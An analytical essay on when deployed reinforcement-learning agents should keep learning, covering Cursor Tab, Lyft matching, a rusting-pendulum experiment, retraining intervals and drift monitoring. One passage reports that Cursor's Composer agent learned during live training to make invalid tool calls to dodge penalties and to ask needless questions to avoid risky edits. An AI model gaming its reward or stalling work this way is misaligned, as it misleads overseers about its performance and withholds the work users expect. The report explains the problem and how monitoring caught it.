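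2. The reward reveals how well the agent is doing in the situations it actually meets.
3. An agent that uses this information will do better than one that settles on a single policy, so the best agents never stop learning.
4. Developers should therefore deploy algorithms that keep learning.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, as the coin example shows. Step 3 also requires that what the agent learns today still applies tomorrow. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a fixed policy with memory can also count as an agent that never stops learning. Behdin and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that a language model's context can serve as a learning rule, but they consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough.

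Another problem is that the definition counts the highest-performing agent as the best, whatever it costs to build, test and supervise. A warehouse that needs 95% of deliveries to succeed may have no reason to replace a fixed policy that achieves 97% with a learner that achieves 98%. Behdin and colleagues observe that designers can count an agent as having settled if it stays close enough to one policy, since real applications have an acceptable range of performance. They also exempt problems with a known solution, such as draughts, which a program solved in 2007.

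### The evidence from Cursor, Lyft and a rusting pendulum

Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion system, is an example of an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs after every action a programmer takes and shows a suggestion only if it is confident enough. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions people accept, and trains the next version on those records, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycles are short partly because the algorithm needs data from the current policy. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab came to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

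If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Suppose programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and accept about 25, so they would reject 54 instead of 75. Having fewer suggestions to reject helps programmers concentrate, but it doesn't give them more useful code.

The ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system in 2021 that updates its estimates of driver value from the outcomes of its own matches. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in the live market and compare the results. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. At 300 million matches a year, $30 million would be 10 cents per match. Lyft's volume can justify a team of engineers for that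 gain, but a warehouse with 200 deliveries a day would gain only $7,300 a year at the same rate.

Neither result, as Behdin and colleagues report it, isolates the effect of continual learning. Doing so would require comparing each system with the same system frozen after a month or retrained every week. Cursor Tab is already close to scheduled retraining, since each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

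Their third case is the sim-to-real gap, which they take as evidence that robots should learn after deployment. The gap is a better argument for a period of learning on the real robot than for learning forever. If the simulator has the wrong friction and the real friction is constant, the robot needs to learn the right value just once. It needs to keep learning only if the gap keeps changing, for example because its joints wear.

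The Rusting Pendulum experiment isolates that kind of change. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there by applying one of seven torques. It observes the rod's position and angular velocity, but not the friction in the joint, which grows roughly with the square of time. Each of the 30 runs was a single episode of 250,000 steps. One agent updated its value estimates at every step, with a constant step size of 0.1. Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updates. With an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had converged. With the rusting one, the learner stayed near its best performance, but the copies got worse as friction built up because they had not learned to apply enough torque.

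This is good evidence that freezing a memoryless policy can hurt performance when the dynamics drift. It is weaker evidence against the alternatives. If friction grows exactly with the square of time, it rises 15 times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as in the first 30,000 steps, so an interval between copies that was short enough early on is much too long later. More frequent copies might have kept up with the drift. A memory-based policy trained across many friction levels might also have done well, since it could infer the friction from how the rod responds to each torque. The experiment tested neither, and Behdin and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate might also narrow the gap.

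### How quickly the world can change before tracking stops paying

The usual reason for continual learning is that the world changes, but learning is useless if the world changes too fast. We can find the limit using the three-action example from earlier, where A earns 1 per step only in the first context, B earns 1 only in the second, and C earns 0.95 in both. Suppose the context switches with probability q < 1/2 after every step.

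An agent that has just played A or B can work out from its reward which context it was in. If it then plays the action that was right for that context, it is right again unless the context has switched, so it earns 1 − q per step on average. Tracking therefore beats C only if

1 − q > 0.95, or q < 0.05

Tracking beats playing C only if a context lasts more than 20 steps on average. Tracking earns 0.999 at q = 0.001 but only 0.8 at q = 0.2. A more elaborate strategy doesn't change the threshold, because an agent can know at most the previous context, and above q = 0.05 even an agent that knows it does better to play C.

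If a compromise policy earns c per step, tracking is worthwhile only when q < 1 − c, so a better compromise requires the world to change more slowly. This threshold assumes that the agent adjusts after one mistake. An agent that makes m mistakes after each switch earns roughly 1 − mq if switches are rare, so it needs q < (1 − c)/m. With c = 0.95 and gradient updates that take 20 mistakes to change the agent's behaviour, contexts have to last at least 400 steps on average.

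The biologist David Stephens reached a similar conclusion about animals in 1991, arguing that change alone does not favour the evolution of learning. Learning helps when the environment differs between generations, so that an inherited preference is often wrong, but is regular enough within a lifetime for experience to remain useful. If the best action is always the same, an inherited preference takes less effort than learning, and if the best action changes from moment to moment, past experience doesn't help to predict it. In the example, C corresponds to the inherited preference and 1 − q to the reliability of experience.

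Dunlap and Stephens tested this theory in 2009 with populations of fruit flies over 30 generations. They varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best action was. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the theory predicts. The flies evolved a capacity to learn, which is more like training a memory-based policy than updating a network's weights after release. The comparison can therefore help decide when an agent should adapt, but not which mechanism it should use.

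### Which changes memory can handle

The tracking rule suits both contexts, so it can handle any number of switches between them without parameter updates. Jeen tested this kind of adaptation on simulated robots whose mass and damping changed without notice. The training values were 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, and the test values were 1 and 2 times normal. The methods performed better with memory than without it.

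The rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" can fail after a change that training did not cover. Suppose a third context appears in which A and B both earn 0 and C still earns 0.95. The rule now alternates between A and B forever and earns nothing. An agent that updates its estimate of each action's value will lower its estimates for A and B until C has the highest estimate. A memory-based policy whose training included the third context would have learned to try C after two failures. Parameter updates are therefore most useful for changes that engineers did not foresee or could not simulate.

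Updates don't guarantee improvement, however. Jeen gave several pretrained agents another 250,000 steps of experience in the environment, and none of the methods consistently improved on its initial performance. Jeen also found that models fine-tuned on a better dataset did no better than models trained on it from scratch, and therefore favoured retraining over fine-tuning.

Learning in deployment can also replace a simulator that would cost too much to build. Jeen developed a controller for heating and cooling systems that starts with three hours of data from the building and updates itself once a day. In tests on simulated buildings, it cut annual emissions by about 30% compared with a conventional rule-based controller. The comparison doesn't show whether the controller could have stopped learning after its first year.

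Language-model agents have an intermediate option. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) proposes adapting agents during deployment without gradient updates, so the model's weights stay frozen. Under the definitions used here, an agent that saves lessons from one task and reads them in the next is a memory-based fixed policy. But its behaviour may change as the saved lessons change, and a test covers only the lessons it had at the time. Developers should treat a large change to the saved lessons as a new version of the agent.

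### When the reward is missing or misleading

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where a trustworthy reward exists, which rules out many robots. In their example, a factory can measure how well a robot vacuum cleaner cleans, but feedback in a home is sporadic. The warehouse robot is in a better position because a scanner can record each bin's arrival. However, the scanner can't detect that the robot frightened someone on the way.

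A reward can also be plentiful but encourage the wrong behaviour. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. Its developers realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so they added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters programmers keep.

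Continual learning makes such errors more dangerous because the agent can find a loophole after testing has ended. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use and releases a new version every five hours. A summary on daily.dev reports modest gains for Composer 1.5, whose edits survived 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* explains that Cursor had been discarding those cases from the training data, so an invalid call let the agent avoid a penalty. Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the rate of edits had fallen.

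If a robot that is still learning on a loading dock finds a loophole in its reward, it may do damage before anyone checks the monitoring data. A coding agent is easier to stop because the programmer can close the editor when it behaves oddly.

### Validating a policy that keeps changing

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's violation risk is below 2% takes 149 test environments. If the policy changes every two hours, testing every version takes 1,788 environments a day. Automated tests can manage that for software, but one robot would need 89 hours even if it made only a single three-minute delivery in each environment.

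*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends different tests for retrained and continually updated models. After retraining a whole model, developers should rerun all their tests against a frozen baseline, because any weight may have changed, and keep the old version so that they can return to it. Periodic tests are less reliable for a continually updated model because its behaviour keeps changing. Developers should therefore monitor it constantly and, whenever the task or data changes, check that performance on earlier tasks has not fallen by more than a set tolerance.

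Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not automatically safer, since it can degrade until it becomes dangerous. They are right that last year's test offers little protection if the floor has changed since. But slow degradation gives engineers time to respond, while a bad update can take effect at once. Their recommendations reflect this risk. They advise monitoring performance and safety limits continuously, keeping a fallback policy ready, and disturbing the rewards and observations during development to see how the learner reacts.

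Engineers can reduce the burden by restricting what the agent may learn. For example, they could let the warehouse robot adjust only its top speed on each aisle, between 0.8 and 1.5 metres per second, and test speeds across that range before release. This limits how much the agent can improve, but it keeps the set of possible policies small enough to test in advance.

An agent that keeps learning also needs suitable settings, such as its step size. If the step size is too small, the agent adapts too slowly when the environment changes, and if it is too large, the agent overreacts to random variation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, propose choosing such settings from logged data. They fit a model of the environment to the logs, let the agent learn inside it under each candidate setting, and pick the setting that yields the most reward during learning.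 Even a model too crude for training a policy can be good enough to rank the settings. But the model can simulate only a limited period, so Zhao and colleagues expect the method to work best for settings that matter mainly in early learning. It may therefore be less suited to choosing a constant step size, which matters for as long as the agent runs.

### When scheduled retraining is enough

Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, but they object that people decide when it happens, often only after performance has fallen. The agent's performance therefore repeatedly declines and then recovers when it is retrained. How much this matters depends on the cost of retraining and how fast performance declines.

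Suppose the losses from an outdated policy grow by a dollars per day for each day since the last retraining, and that retraining, including tests, costs K dollars. With an interval of T days, the average daily cost is

aT/2 + K/T

which is lowest at T = √(2K/a). If wear adds one failed delivery a day every ten days, and each failure costs $50, then a is $5. At a retraining cost of $4,000, the best interval is 40 days. If automated tests bring the cost down to $40, it is 4 days. Continual learning is the limit of this process as updates become almost free, and the cost of testing is usually what prevents them from being free.

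The policy must also stay adequate until the end of each retraining interval. After 40 days, the robot fails on 4 more of its 200 daily deliveries, or 2%. If its success rate started at 97%, it has fallen to the required 95%. If it started at 96%, the engineers have to retrain the robot within 20 days, even if the formula gives a longer interval.

A team that keeps its agent learning must also decide how much old data to keep. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) challenges the common assumption that a learner should retain everything, because old experience can conflict with present conditions. But an agent that starts afresh performs badly while it relearns. Under controlled drift, a method that trained on a window of recent tasks did better than methods that trained on all tasks together or on each one separately.

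A friction estimate shows the trade-off. Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and true friction falls by 0.0001 per delivery. Averaging the last n measurements, one per delivery, gives an expected squared error of about

0.05²/n + (0.0001 · n/2)²

The first term is random error, which shrinks with more data, and the second is the error from using old data. The total is lowest with a window of about 79 deliveries, which gives a typical error of 0.007. The typical error rises to 0.016 with 10 deliveries and 0.05 with 1,000. If the floor wore more slowly, a longer window would be better.

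### Monitoring a fixed policy

Whoever deploys a fixed policy needs to know when it stops being adequate. If the system records the return of every episode, they can track it directly. If not, they can combine several indirect measures:

- **Inputs:** whether payloads, light levels and wheel slip still fall within the training range and occur about as often.
- **Predictions:** whether a model of the robot's motion still predicts its next position as accurately as it did at launch.
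- **Behaviour:** how often the robot brakes hard, stops or calls for help, and how often staff take over.
- **Audits:** how a person judges a random sample of completed deliveries.

Only audits directly measure whether the policy succeeds. The other three can change for harmless reasons, such as a new wall colour, and the policy can start to fail without a change in any of them.

The next decision is how large a change should trigger an alarm. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would look like chance one at a time. Let z be the latest reading minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. After each reading, the test updates a running total:

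S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. In normal conditions z averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 at each reading keeps pulling S back towards zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches 5 after about 10 readings. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls in the average.

With these standard settings, false alarms are about 465 readings apart on average, provided the readings are independent and normally distributed. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the average delay from about 10 readings to 8, but false alarms then come every 168 readings. Smaller changes take longer to detect, with a shift of half a standard deviation taking about 38 readings at the threshold of 5.

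With one reading an hour, the standard settings give a false alarm about every 19 days. If the engineers monitor ten unrelated measures this way, they will get a false alarm about every two days and may begin to ignore the alarms. False alarms are even more frequent when readings depend on one another, such as wheel slip on successive trips down the same wet aisle. Averaging readings over a longer period can reduce false alarms, as can raising the threshold, though a higher threshold delays detection.

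Engineers should investigate an alarm before retraining the policy. If wheel slip has risen because the roof is leaking, they should repair the roof. If audits show that deliveries still succeed, they can update the normal range and leave the policy alone. If the policy is failing, they can retrain it, and slow the robot down or close the aisle in the meantime.

### Choosing among the options

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning when the system receives a reward after deployment, its performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is too costly, too slow or insufficient. By this test, a team that can retrain cheaply and in time doesn't need it. The tracking example adds a fourth condition, that changes last long enough for the agent to benefit from what it learns.

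It is sensible to start at the top of the table and move down only when tests or monitoring show that the simpler option is inadequate.

| Option | When it fits | What it requires | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless fixed policy | The agent observes everything it needs, or one compromise is good enough in every context | Tests in held-out contexts and monitoring after launch | Adjusting to the payload, which a scale reports |
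| Memory-based fixed policy | Hidden conditions vary within the range covered in training, and the agent can identify them before a mistake is costly | Training and tests that include those changes | Slowing down after the wheels slip in a damp aisle |
| Scheduled retraining | Conditions drift beyond the training range, or goals change, but the policy stays adequate until the next release | Recent data, a full set of tests for each version and a saved copy of the old one | Worn floors, a new shelf layout or a new rule for glassware |
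| Continual learning | Unforeseen changes come too fast for retraining but last long enough to learn from, and the gain exceeds the cost of supervision | A trustworthy reward, limits on what can change, constant monitoring and a tested fallback | Assigning orders across a very large fleet as demand shifts, but probably not steering a single robot |
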